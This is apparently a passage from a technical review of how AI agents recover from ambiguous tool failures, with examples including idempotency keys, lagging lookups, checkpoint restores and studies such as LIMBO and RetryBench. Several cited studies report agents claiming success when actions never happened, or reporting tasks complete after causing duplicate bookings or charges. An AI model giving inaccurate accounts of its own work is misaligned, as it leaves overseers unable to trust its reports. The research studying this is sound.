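Agents that checked first could have succeeded in both versions. If the agents had just retried, they would have done well when the operation had not taken effect, because later calls worked normally. The pattern instead suggests most agents took "submitted" to mean "done" and moved on. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant record nor successfully retried the operation.

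Sun's models often repeated work, while these agents more often left work undone. The error messages may explain the difference, because a timeout looks like a failure and "submitted" looks like progress. Anyone who tests an agent only with timeouts could miss its tendency to leave work undone.

Many of the models in *AGIBenchmark* were also weak at the tasks themselves. In ordinary conditions, the best two completed 22 of the full set of 24 tasks, but three completed none. Some runs without a successful check may therefore reflect general difficulty using tools. This difficulty can't explain the whole drop from 70 completions to 14, since the same models attempted the same tasks in both conditions.

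Stronger models are much better at this. In Li's tests, frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of writes whose replies were lost. The instruction mattered more for weaker models. When Li removed it, their duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% on faults that a check could have resolved. A shop that uses a cheaper model for routine customer service should therefore put the check in its instructions or in the harness.

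### Whether the agent reads the evidence correctly

An agent can also check and reach the wrong conclusion. A software practitioner's blog post, *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026), describes an agent that searched for a real event and missed it. The agent had put a display name into a field that required an identifier, and the service returned an empty list instead of an error. The agent ran a second query to confirm that the tool worked, but that query left out the faulty part. Another search returned so much text that the harness saved it to a file, which the agent never opened.

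The same mistake at step 7 could result in two vans. If the agent searches for "order 5512" in a field meant for booking numbers, it may get an empty list and book again. A read-back written and tested in advance avoids this error, but it works only for the service it was written for.

An agent's account of what it did is also poor evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by models from eight families for cases where the agent claimed success but the records showed the action had never happened. These cases made up 45% to 48% of failed runs in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks. A resumed agent that reads "courier booked" in the earlier run's history still needs to check the courier's records.

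Even with accurate evidence, a model may choose the wrong next step. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna's choices after a timeout depended on how the prompt described a spare key. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a model's choices also affect one another. Waiting for one uncertain step can use up the time needed for another, and an operator may not answer before the deadline.

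One experiment tested two models running on local machines in 58 pairs of trials. In one trial of each pair, the model received only the task and the evidence, and in the other it also received a recommended next action from a conventional planning program. In both, a safety check blocked any action that could cause a violation, such as a duplicate, in any situation consistent with the evidence. With the evidence alone, the models completed the task in a way the evidence could confirm in 9 of 58 trials. With the planner's advice, they did so in 30, and they proposed 272 actions rather than 399.

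The planner had information that a shop would probably lack, including a list of times when each earlier request might take effect. In a test without a language model, the researchers compared the planner with three simpler methods on 37 cases, and all four completed 28. Simple rules might therefore have given the models equally good advice, but the researchers didn't test this.

The safety check is easier to adapt to the delivery run. The agent could decide where to look for the courier booking, while the harness blocked a second request until the evidence ruled out a booking from the first.

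## Deciding whether a step took effect

Blocking a second courier request until evidence rules out a first booking works only if the shop can get that evidence. The four approaches differ in how much they depend on it. An agent that investigates relies on being able to look up the outcome, and a harness that reverses steps has to know which ones happened. Idempotency keys make knowing the outcome less important. Holding effects back leaves fewer calls with unknown outcomes, but a call that has been sent can still time out.

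Li studied what a caller can learn from outside the service, using two short proofs and a test called LIMBO, in which agents carried out 25,930 simulated tasks.

### How a careful check can lead to two vans

Suppose the courier request times out at 10:00. The courier company ignores idempotency keys, and its list of bookings runs two minutes behind. The agent checks the list twice before booking again. Either the company never executed the original request, or the request is waiting in a queue and will take effect at 10:12.

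| Time | What the agent does | If the request never executed | If the request is in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | gets a timeout | no reply | no reply |
| 10:02 | checks the list | empty | empty |
| 10:05 | checks again | empty | empty |
| 10:06 | books again | accepted | accepted |
| 10:08 | checks, then closes the case | one booking | one booking |
| 10:12 | nothing | nothing happens | the original request takes effect |
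| 10:14 | nothing | one booking | two bookings |

The agent sees the same thing in both columns until it closes the case. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an accurate answer from a final one. The empty list was accurate, because there was no booking at 10:05, but it was not final, because the original request could still take effect.

### Why checking alone cannot be enough

Li's first proposition shows that a better checking routine would not have helped the agent. It concerns a request that is not idempotent, carries no key and times out at *t₀*. The service either never executes the request or executes it at *t₀ + δ*, and reads lag by *λ*. The agent may check, wait and retry in any pattern, as long as its actions depend only on what it observes.

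The proposition is that if the agent is certain to complete the task within a time *T* when the request never executed, it is certain to create a duplicate whenever *δ > T + λ*. The proof takes four steps:

1. If the service never executed the request, only a second request can complete the task. The agent therefore sends one at some time *tᵣ*, no later than *t₀ + T*.
2. If the original request is merely late, its effect stays invisible until *t₀ + δ + λ*, which is after *tᵣ*. Up to *tᵣ*, the agent has received the same answers in both cases.
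3. The same answers lead to the same actions, so the agent also sends a second request when the original is late.
4. The original then takes effect at *t₀ + δ*, and there are two effects.

In the timeline, *T* is 6 minutes, *λ* is 2 and *δ* is 12, so the condition holds. Waiting longer only raises the queue delay needed to cause a duplicate. An agent that waits an hour before rebooking will still cause one if the original request spends more than 62 minutes in the queue.

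The proof leaves some options open. The agent can decline to retry and report that it doesn't know, although the customer may then get no parcel. The courier company can offer a status query that reports whether a request is still in progress, so the answers in the two columns would differ. Or the company can promise a limit *Δ* on how long it works on a request. The agent then waits until *t₀ + Δ + λ* and checks the list once. With a 15-minute limit, the agent could conclude from an empty list at 10:17 that the request had not taken effect and never would.

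According to Li, few services document such a limit. Zhu and colleagues add that watching a service for a while doesn't establish one. They also treat the limit on the original request separately from the limit on any retry, because a retry can have its own delay.

### The LIMBO test

LIMBO measures how often agents run into this problem and others that a check can solve. It simulates six services: social media, billing, help-desk tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote twelve task templates for them, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. Each task ends with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

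The services differ in how reliably an agent can check whether a step took effect. The billing list is always up to date, but the sent-mail folder can lag by two minutes and one social network's list of posts by three. Another social network has no such list. Of the eleven kinds of write that are not idempotent, only two accept idempotency keys.

Li injected twelve kinds of fault at the point where a service receives a request. When a fault is ambiguous, the agent gets the same reply, byte for byte, whether or not the service acted. A hidden ledger records every effect, including those that arrive after the agent has stopped, and a program compares the ledger with what the task required. If the agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the task can count as complete but not as exactly-once.

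An agent could wait on a simulated clock, look things up, list doubtful operations in its final report, or ask an on-call operator, who answered correctly after 15 simulated minutes. Li tested nine models from five companies, mostly in a minimal harness, and ran some of them in three harnesses that developers use for real work: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

### What the agents did

The table gives the share of runs that ended with a duplicate when the service had carried out the request. It leaves out GPT-4.1, an older model that completed only part of the test.

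| Fault | What the agent saw | What happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | timeout | done once | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | server error | done once | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | timeout | done 90 seconds after sending | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | success | done twice | 74% | 75% |

After a lost acknowledgement, the frontier models usually checked whether the step had taken effect, found that it had, and continued without repeating it. A server error was harder to handle because it looks like a definite failure. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini got a server error after the mail service had already sent the message, so it sent the message again and reported the task complete.

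When the service had never executed the request, agents completed the task 99% of the time and created duplicates in 0.6% of runs, so the frontier models didn't get their low scores by refusing to act.

The same careful behaviour failed when writes committed late. Agents repeated the write within a minute of the timeout in 297 runs, and 69% of those runs ended with a duplicate. Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating it, and all of them created a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a list that lagged. They waited for the documented lag, but counted it from the error instead of from when the original write would take effect, which they didn't know. If a post takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it and the list lags by three minutes, checking three minutes after the timeout can be too early.

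Not repeating the write worked much better. Of the 84 late-commit runs in which agents never repeated it, 99% ended with exactly one effect. GPT-6 Astra created a duplicate in 25% of late-commit runs, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. So a model's judgement still matters here, but for deciding when to stop rather than how to check whether the write took effect.

The agent has even less room for judgement when a request is redelivered. It sends one request, the network delivers it twice, and the agent gets an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to investigate. Eight of the nine models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%, probably because the remaining quarter of writes accept keys or are naturally harmless to repeat.

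Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the tool contract, meaning what the service guarantees about its calls. When an immediate check could reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. When it couldn't, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. These shares depend on which models and services Li chose to include, and Li split the faults this way after registering the analysis plan. The planned analysis, which pooled all these faults, attributed 36% to the contract, 9% to the model, and most of the rest to the type of fault.

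### When a list is worse than no list

Agents did better on writes they had no way to check. When a fault had occurred and the write had gone through or would do so later, the duplicate rates for writes without keys were:

| Can the agent look up the result? | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| No | 13% |
| Yes, in a list that is up to date | 28% |
| Yes, in a list that lags | 31% |

Frontier agents asked the operator in 87% of runs when they had nothing to check. If a list was available, they checked that instead, but requests still in progress did not appear on it.

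This result is about misplaced trust, and removing lists because of it would be a mistake. Only one service in LIMBO lacked a list, and the operator was always right. An up-to-date list was very useful when an acknowledgement was lost. Among agents that looked before repeating a write, 0.8% created a duplicate with an up-to-date list, compared with 13.4% with a lagging one.

Developers can help by stating the lag in the tool's description. When Li removed those statements, the duplicate rate in a matched set of runs rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent didn't help.

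Real services also have lagging reads, sometimes alongside reliable ones. Stripe's *Search* guide warns developers not to search for a charge right after making it. New data normally becomes searchable in under a minute, but it can take longer during an outage. Stripe's list functions don't have this delay, so an agent checking on the 120-dollar refund should list refunds instead of searching for one. The search delay may be longer than normal when the agent checks, because an outage is also a likely cause of the timeout that prompted the check.

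Even with direct access to a database, it can be easy to misjudge whether a step took effect. Trofimov and Novikov compared database snapshots to find the changes made by failed blocks of code. An early version of their tool skipped large tables, so every shopping cart appeared unchanged. They also at first labelled seven recoveries harmless because the snapshots didn't cover the tables the agents had written to.

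### Why repeating with the same key works

Li's second proposition assumes a service that executes the request for each key at most once, answers a repeat with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent then achieves exactly-once execution by resending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. This holds whether the original request never executed, succeeded, is late, stopped halfway or arrived twice.

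The request takes effect exactly once. Every copy carries the same key, including the one still in the queue, so at most one can take effect. The agent keeps sending the request until the service acknowledges it, so at least one does.

In the timeline, the agent would have sent the original request with a key such as "5512-courier". At 10:01 it sends the same request again, with the same key, and gets a booking number. When the original comes out of the queue at 10:12, the courier company recognises the key and does nothing. The agent can therefore recover without ever learning what was happening at 10:00. The proof assumes that the service keeps the key for long enough and eventually returns a useful reply. These assumptions don't always hold, as Stripe's saved errors show.

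To see what keys would change, Li ran four of the models again with services that accepted a key on every write that wasn't already idempotent:

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys available |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading error | 21% | 6% |
| Batch half finished | 25% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Across all the faults in this comparison, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without being told to.

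The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the retry used a new one. After late commits, agents repeated a write with its original key 432 times without creating a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the repeats created a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries created duplicates. Adding a key only after the timeout doesn't help prevent a duplicate, because the request already in the queue doesn't have that key.

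*UndoBench* offers independent support. Sah and colleagues found that simple retries after lost replies created a duplicate in all 400 trials on five workflows without keys or database constraints. On another workflow, a database rule that allowed only one copy of a change blocked every repeat.

A small trial by Trofimov and Novikov found less benefit from letting agents choose their own keys. They took 17 episodes in which an agent's code had failed partway through and had the open model gpt-oss-20b continue, choosing a key for each operation. Five continuations did harm when the software enforced the keys, compared with six when there were no keys. The model tended to invent a new key when it rewrote the code for the same operation. Seventeen episodes with one small model can't overturn Li's result, but the agent in Li's runs usually repeated a single call, which is easier to recognise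 as the same operation than a rewritten program.

### Waiting compared with keys

If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can still wait. Li tested this by having the harness intercept a repeated request, hold it for a set time plus the documented lag, and then check whether the original had taken effect. In one set of runs, late requests always took effect after 90 seconds. In another, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Each cell gives the share of runs that were exactly-once, followed by the average length of a run in simulated minutes:

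| Method | Fixed delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
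| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than using keys, because agents sometimes didn't send a key the first time. Waiting is therefore the better choice for a shop whose courier company guarantees an answer within two minutes.

With the longer delays, waiting improved the results slowly. Li drew these delays from a log-uniform distribution, which means that for a wait of *Δ* seconds, the chance that the original request has taken effect by then is

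*P(δ ≤ Δ) = ln(Δ / 40) / ln(7200 / 40)*.

Each doubling of the wait adds only about 13 percentage points to the share of delays covered. An hour's wait covers 87% of delays by this formula, and it covered 82% of the cases in Li's sample.

No delay in this test exceeded two hours, so waiting slightly longer would have resolved every case. But the harness had no access to this limit, and a real service may not have one. Li acknowledges that the shape of the distribution was a modelling choice and that the exact success rates depend on it. The comparison with keys depends on it much less, since keys did about equally well with both kinds of delay.

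### Software between the agent and the service

A harness can add safeguards without changing the model or the service. To measure the most that such safeguards could achieve, Li built a reference program that had complete information, including about requests still in progress. It blocked any repeat of a write that was going to succeed. With this program and the original services, 87% of runs were exactly-once. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redelivery, which the program couldn't stop because it happens after the request has left the harness.

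Realistic safeguards were less effective. Many software libraries retry automatically after timeouts and server errors, without notifying the program that uses them. Adding automatic retries cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because each lost acknowledgement caused a duplicate action before any error reached the model.

Li also rebuilt the verify-before-retry wrapper from the previous section. It changed the result by no more than one percentage point for three of the four models and raised the weakest model's success rate from 59% to 62%. Mansoor and colleagues had warned that without keys, a small window for duplicates remains. LIMBO contains many late commits, which fall into that window.

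A more elaborate safeguard added keys where services accepted them, checked again after the documented lag, blocked unverifiable repeats and reported unknown outcomes to the model. It raised the weakest model's success rate from 59% to 76% but made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late commits. After being told that the safeguard would verify any identical retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. It relied on the check instead of asking, but the check couldn't detect requests still in progress.

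The choice of harness made little difference. With the same models, duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30% across the four harnesses. Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in all four, and its duplicate rates were 35% to 37% with the original services and 0% once every write accepted a key.

### Duplicates that nobody reports

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs in the main experiment that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. These reports weren't necessarily dishonest or careless, because after a redelivery the agent had seen only a success message, and after a late commit it may have finished before the second effect appeared. But a manager at the shop who reads only the final reports would have no reason to check the courier bookings.

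The agents also showed no sign of taking more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write, such as an email, without checking first in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much carries over to real services

LIMBO's percentages describe what happens after faults that Li introduced deliberately, so they don't measure how often a shop's courier company will be late or its network will deliver a request twice. If late commits are rare, a frontier model that checks before retrying may almost never create a duplicate. The services were simulations, though Li modelled them on documented ones. Runs built from the same twelve templates also resemble one another, and Li accounted for this similarity, which makes the intervals wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's duplicate rate after late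 commits was 68%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 82%.

Removing the instruction to act exactly once raised the duplicate rate after late commits from 58% to 71% in a matched set of runs.

LIMBO's main measure also covers only part of the harm. Trofimov and Novikov confirmed 30 harmful recoveries in the AppWorld recordings, and a third of these were not duplicates. In those cases, the agents had made other mistakes, such as deleting a user's data or ordering the wrong product. Finding out whether the last step took effect wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes.

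Late commits may well happen outside simulations. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires a server to treat a request as cancelled and send nothing more if the client closes the connection on which it expects a reply. But it only advises the server to stop work as soon as practical, so a tool may finish the job after the agent has disconnected. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that since July 2026, a client whose connection breaks has to send the request again with a new request number. The number therefore can't serve as an idempotency key, although a tool can still ask for a key of its own.

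The same revision moved long-running tasks into an optional extension that lets a client check a task's status. Li would go further and have such protocols include a standard field for keys, a status query for every write, and published limits on lag and processing time.

### Consequences for the four approaches

LIMBO supports keys most strongly, but only where the service accepts them. If the courier's service doesn't, the shop can't tell from its log whether the booking went through.

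Letting the agent investigate makes sense for lost replies, at least with a capable model and an up-to-date list. It doesn't help with late commits, because even a more capable model would see the same empty list. It would help if the shop told the agent how far each list lags and that an empty list doesn't prove a timed-out request has ended.

Li didn't test holding effects back. But late commits are a problem for Atomix because it seals a transaction only when no call is still in progress, and the harness can't determine from outside whether a timed-out courier request is.

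Reversing an effect requires the same missing information. If the shop decided at 10:06 to cancel the courier, it would find no booking to cancel, and the van would still come.

Reversal is more useful later, once it is clear which steps took effect. A program that compared the shop's orders with its courier bookings at 11:00 would find two bookings for order 5512 and could cancel one, perhaps for a fee. LIMBO would still count a duplicate, but only one van would come. The shop would have to run this comparison on a schedule, because the agent closed the case at 10:08 and reported success.

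## Deciding whether a step can safely be repeated

At 10:06 in the courier example, the agent sent a second booking request while the first was still in a queue. A key would have made this safe only if the courier company recognised the second request as a repeat. The case for keys and logs depends on a retry sending the same request again. Researchers who study restored agents dispute that it will, because a model may write the request differently each time.

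### When a retry is justified

In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues give a rule that resembles RFC 9110's two exceptions for repeating a request. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that a request with this key cannot cause a second effect. Without that guarantee, it is justified only if the first attempt has ended without effect in every situation consistent with the evidence:

*AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]*

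Here *a* is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one, *o* is what the agent has observed, and *c* is what the service guarantees. *W(o, c)* is the set of situations consistent with *o* and *c*. *Terminal(w)* means that in situation *w* the first attempt is over and cannot take effect later. *EffectFree(w)* means that in situation *w* the first attempt has had no effect.

*ProtectedReplay* requires that the caller use the key from the original request, that the operation and its details be unchanged, and that the service still have the key stored. If no situation fits the evidence, the second half of the formula is true by default, so Liu and colleagues tell the caller to treat that case as an error, not as permission to repeat the step.

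Suppose a request times out and a lookup finds nothing. Three situations fit this evidence, and the table gives the number of effects in each:

| Action | First attempt ended without effect | First attempt is still running | First attempt took effect, but the lookup is out of date | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | one | one | one | yes |
| Retry with a changed key | one | two | two | no |
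| Wait, or report the outcome as unknown | none yet | one | one | not a retry |
| Stop and report success | none | one | one | not a retry |

Waiting and stopping produce the same number of effects, but waiting leaves the task open. If the agent stops and reports success, nobody looks for the missing booking.

Under the rule, whether a decision is justified depends on the evidence available at the time. Booking again at 10:06 would have been just as unjustified if the first request had been lost and the customer had received exactly one parcel.

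### Whether models choose the right key

Liu and colleagues tested whether models make the right choice when the prompt contains all the necessary information. The four tasks were to start an automated build, open an issue, publish a software release and post a review comment. In each case, the request had timed out and a lookup had found nothing.

The prompt gave the original key and explained that the service would merge repeats with that key. It also warned that a different key gave no protection and that the lookup might be out of date. The right choice was therefore to retry with the original key. In three of the four versions, the researchers added a line containing a second key, which was useless. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on how that line described it:

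| Description of the useless key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the useless key | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the original key in 40 of 40 trials with every version. Luna showed the same pattern as before with three new wordings of each kind. It chose correctly in 27 of 120 trials when the line described the useless key as some kind of recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral.

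The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the words "recovery key" may have sounded like a recommendation. They chose the wordings themselves, switched off the models' reasoning and allowed one decision per trial, so the figures don't predict how often Luna would make this mistake in real use. But a stray key is plausible, since the history of the delivery run could contain one key for the refund and another for the stock reservation. An agent looking for the courier's key might pick either by mistake.

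Counting only final results would hide some of these mistakes. Liu and colleagues worked out the outcome of each decision in all three situations. With the "candidate recovery key", 41 of the 120 outcomes had exactly one effect and a finished recovery, but 11 of those came from retries with the useless key that happened to do no harm.

In another experiment, the prompt included no key and no information about how reliable the lookup was. No retry was justified under the rule, yet Terra retried in 358 of 384 trials and the older GPT-5.4 in 290. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. The researchers don't count these retries as errors, because the prompt contained too little information for a model to apply the rule. But the order of a list should not affect whether a customer gets a second refund, which is a reason to have the harness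 apply the rule.

A good score on a single decision is also weak evidence of how a model will behave over a whole run. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 trials. In Li's longer tasks, it created a duplicate in 65% of runs with a late commit. The tasks and settings differed, but a model that declines to retry once may still retry several steps later.

### Why a restored agent may send a different request

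A durable-execution log stores the model's output, so a replay sends the request the model originally wrote. If the harness instead restores a checkpoint from before the model wrote the request, the model has to write it again. The new request may have a different reference number or wording, or the agent may choose another plan. Turning off random sampling doesn't fully prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

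*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send 500 dollars. The agent generates a random reference number and completes the transfer. The next service it calls returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again with a new reference number. The bank checks for duplicates by comparing these numbers and finds no match, so the recipient gets 1,000 dollars in total.

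The researchers tried this with a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. All 10 restored runs duplicated the transfer, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but the test was small and used one fairly old model. The checkpoint came just before the transfer, so the restored agent had no memory of the transfer. A stronger agent that checked the account first might have noticed that it had already gone through. Saving the reference before the first attempt would have helped only if the harness kept it where the restore wouldn't overwrite it.

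Zheng, Yang and colleagues also looked for reports of similar trouble in 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45, with some for every framework. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a run resumed. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem and said the framework's design made it hard to fix. CrewAI users reported that whole runs happened twice and emails were sent again. In n8n, retries led to repeated charges.

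The survey shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs. The reports also vary. In one complaint about the code editor Cursor, undoing one agent's work also undid the work of others, which is a different fault. Developers may have fixed some of the problems since the survey ended in March 2026.

Restoring an old state can also bring back permissions that the run has already used up.

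### One key for each intention

Duplicates in LIMBO came from missing or changed keys, so Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. The harness must therefore detect when two requests have the same purpose. In LIMBO, each tool had a machine-readable description, hidden from the agent, that listed the fields identifying a write's purpose.

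Computing the key from the whole request is easier but less reliable after a restore. The wrapper built by Mansoor and colleagues uses

*k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)*.

A *hash* is a short code computed from the data, and rewritten content or a later time period almost always gives a different one.

Suppose the 120-dollar refund went through and the harness then restored a checkpoint from before it. The payment service accepts keys. The result depends on what the agent changes the second time:

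| What the agent changes | Key computed from the whole request | Key fixed by the harness for "refund, order 5512, lost parcel" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the service returns the first result | the service returns the first result |
| The note explaining the refund | second refund | error, because the details differ |
| The amount, from 120 dollars to 115 | second refund | error, because the details differ |
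| The method, from a card refund to store credit | store credit on top of the refund | the same, unless the harness covers both methods with one rule |

The errors occur because Stripe and similar services compare a repeated request with the original. An error is better than a second refund, but the agent still can't continue. The harness should therefore save the complete request along with the key and resend the saved copy. If the agent has a good reason to refund 115 dollars instead, the harness should treat that as a new decision rather than a retry.

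The case in the last row is the hardest to prevent. Store credit may come from a different service, which has never received the first key. The harness can stop it only if somebody has specified that an order should get a card refund or store credit, but not both.

### Returning the recorded result or starting a new branch

A harness can also intercept a repeated call before it reaches the service. AWS recommends searching a store of past results for the same key before each operation. If the harness finds a successful result, it returns that result instead of calling the service again. This prevents the operation from being repeated even if the service ignores keys, provided that the harness received and saved the first result.

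This method needs a key that stays the same. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a way to recognise repeats without one. Software between the agent and its tools would record every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record, ignoring fields that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and concentrating on those that express a purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. The result would determine the next step:

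- If the calls are equivalent, the software returns the recorded reply and doesn't run the tool. This is a replay.
- If they differ, the software blocks the new call and shows the agent the earlier one. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the run, called a fork.

In the transfer example, the new reference number wouldn't matter, and the agent would receive the bank's original confirmation. If the restored agent tried to pay someone else, it would first learn that 500 dollars had already gone out. The fork option exists because people sometimes restore a checkpoint to try something different.

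The researchers haven't built this system. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call, and that either kind of mistake would cause harm. If it treats a refund for a second lost parcel as a repeat of the first refund, the customer doesn't get the money. If it treats a reworded email as a new message, it blocks the email, but the agent could then fork and send it.

A stricter comparison avoids some of these judgements. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a way to debug groups of agents by replaying a recorded run up to a chosen point. The replay returns a recorded result only if the new call strictly matches the old one, and any mismatch ends it. This suits debugging, where developers can reset the outside world or isolate the run from it. In live use, ending the replay wouldn't determine whether the mismatched call should be sent.

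### Going back without repeating earlier steps

The risk of a different request disappears for any step that the model doesn't have to redo. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, use this in a system that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point. It saves a checkpoint at each model call,

*dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)*,

where *cₜ* is the text the model is working from and *sₜ* is the state of its working files. When the agent decides to go back, the following happens:

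1. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned since then.
2. The software restores the files and the text from that checkpoint and adds the note.
3. A new process works through the steps before the checkpoint. It takes every model reply and tool result from the log and doesn't contact the model or run the tools.
4. From the checkpoint onwards, the agent works live again.

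Side effects from before the checkpoint therefore don't happen twice. But the log doesn't prevent later ones from being repeated, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't undo anything outside the working files. If the agent in the delivery run went back from step 7 to the end of step 5, it wouldn't issue the refund again. But the email would still be in the customer's inbox, and the agent could send another unless its note mentioned the first.

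The researchers tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had missed.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start over, with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the text | 65.9% |
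| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Returning to an earlier point helped a great deal when it restored both the files and the agent's memory. Restoring only the memory made the agent do worse than if it had carried on. A restored agent is in much the same position with outside services, which keep the effects of steps it no longer remembers. The tasks involved files and code, so the drop may not be the same size for emails and payments.

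### Checking a restore exactly

In a later paper, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the comparing model with a formal check. They consider an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and merges that branch back into the run. If the harness considers only the restored state, the agent may request approval again or buy from L as well.

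Their solution is a record that the agent can't change. It links every call *x* to the real-world action *d* that the call refers to. If *D* is the set of actions already authorised, the harness treats a call as

- *new(x, d)* when *d* is not in *D*, and gives it a fresh authorisation
- *reuse(x, d)* when *d* is in *D*, and gives it the existing authorisation and any saved result.

The restored approval request refers to the same action as the original, so the school doesn't have to approve the purchase again. In the delivery run, two requests to refund order 5512 for the same lost parcel would count as the same action, however the model worded them, but a refund for another parcel would be a separate action.

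Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that these links are necessary. Two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorisations but require opposite decisions because the links between them differ. The tool's name and the text of the call aren't enough to recover a missing link. This limits any method that compares text, including the one proposed in ACRFence. A model might be right most of the time, but only the record shows for certain whether "approve purchase 42" is a repeat.

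The check also covers what happens after the restore. It lists every permitted way to finish the task, then removes any that could prevent a result the task still requires. Removing one option can make another unsafe, so the check repeats this until nothing changes. The harness may allow any option that remains. If none remain, the check produces a proof that there is no safe way to continue.

One of the paper's examples is a software team that wants to keep two plans open. The normal plan is to get approval and then deploy. The emergency plan is to deploy first and file a report afterwards. The team's policy permits both plans but never allows approval after deployment. The check proceeds as follows:

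1. It starts with both orders, "approve, deploy" and "deploy, report".
2. It removes "deploy, report", because deploying first would make the normal plan impossible to finish.
3. It then removes "approve, deploy", because the emergency plan no longer has any way to finish.
4. Nothing remains, so it rejects the combination, although each plan is safe alone.

A decision holds only for the record the harness checked. If another tool call goes through in the meantime, the harness must check again before it restores or merges anything.

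The researchers verified the core of the checker in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and it passed all 19 tests written for the paper. For tasks with between 2 and 128 possible results, accepting a change took at most 54 milliseconds. The main risk is that the checker slows down when many steps can happen in any order. Listing the 720 possible orders of six steps took about 50 milliseconds, but ten steps have more than 3.6 million.

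The larger difficulty is that somebody has to define the permitted steps, the policy and what counts as the same action, and every tool call has to pass through the harness. An agent that invents a new way to help a customer would need new definitions before it could use it. The check also deals with authorisation, which comes before the request goes out, so it would prevent a second authorisation of the same courier booking but can't determine whether the first request reached the courier company.

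### Steps 3 to 7 of the delivery run

Suppose the payment service accepts keys, and the warehouse holds at most one replacement for each order. The help desk, the mail provider and the courier company do neither. If the shop is tempted to repeat any of these steps, the rule gives the following answers:

| Step | Would the service recognise a repeat? | Is a repeat justified? | What the harness should do |
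|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Open a ticket | no | no, because the ticket exists | return the recorded ticket number |
| 4. Refund 120 dollars | yes, with the original key and details | yes, while the service keeps the key | return the recorded result |
| 5. Reserve replacement stock | yes, if the request names order 5512 | yes | return the recorded result |
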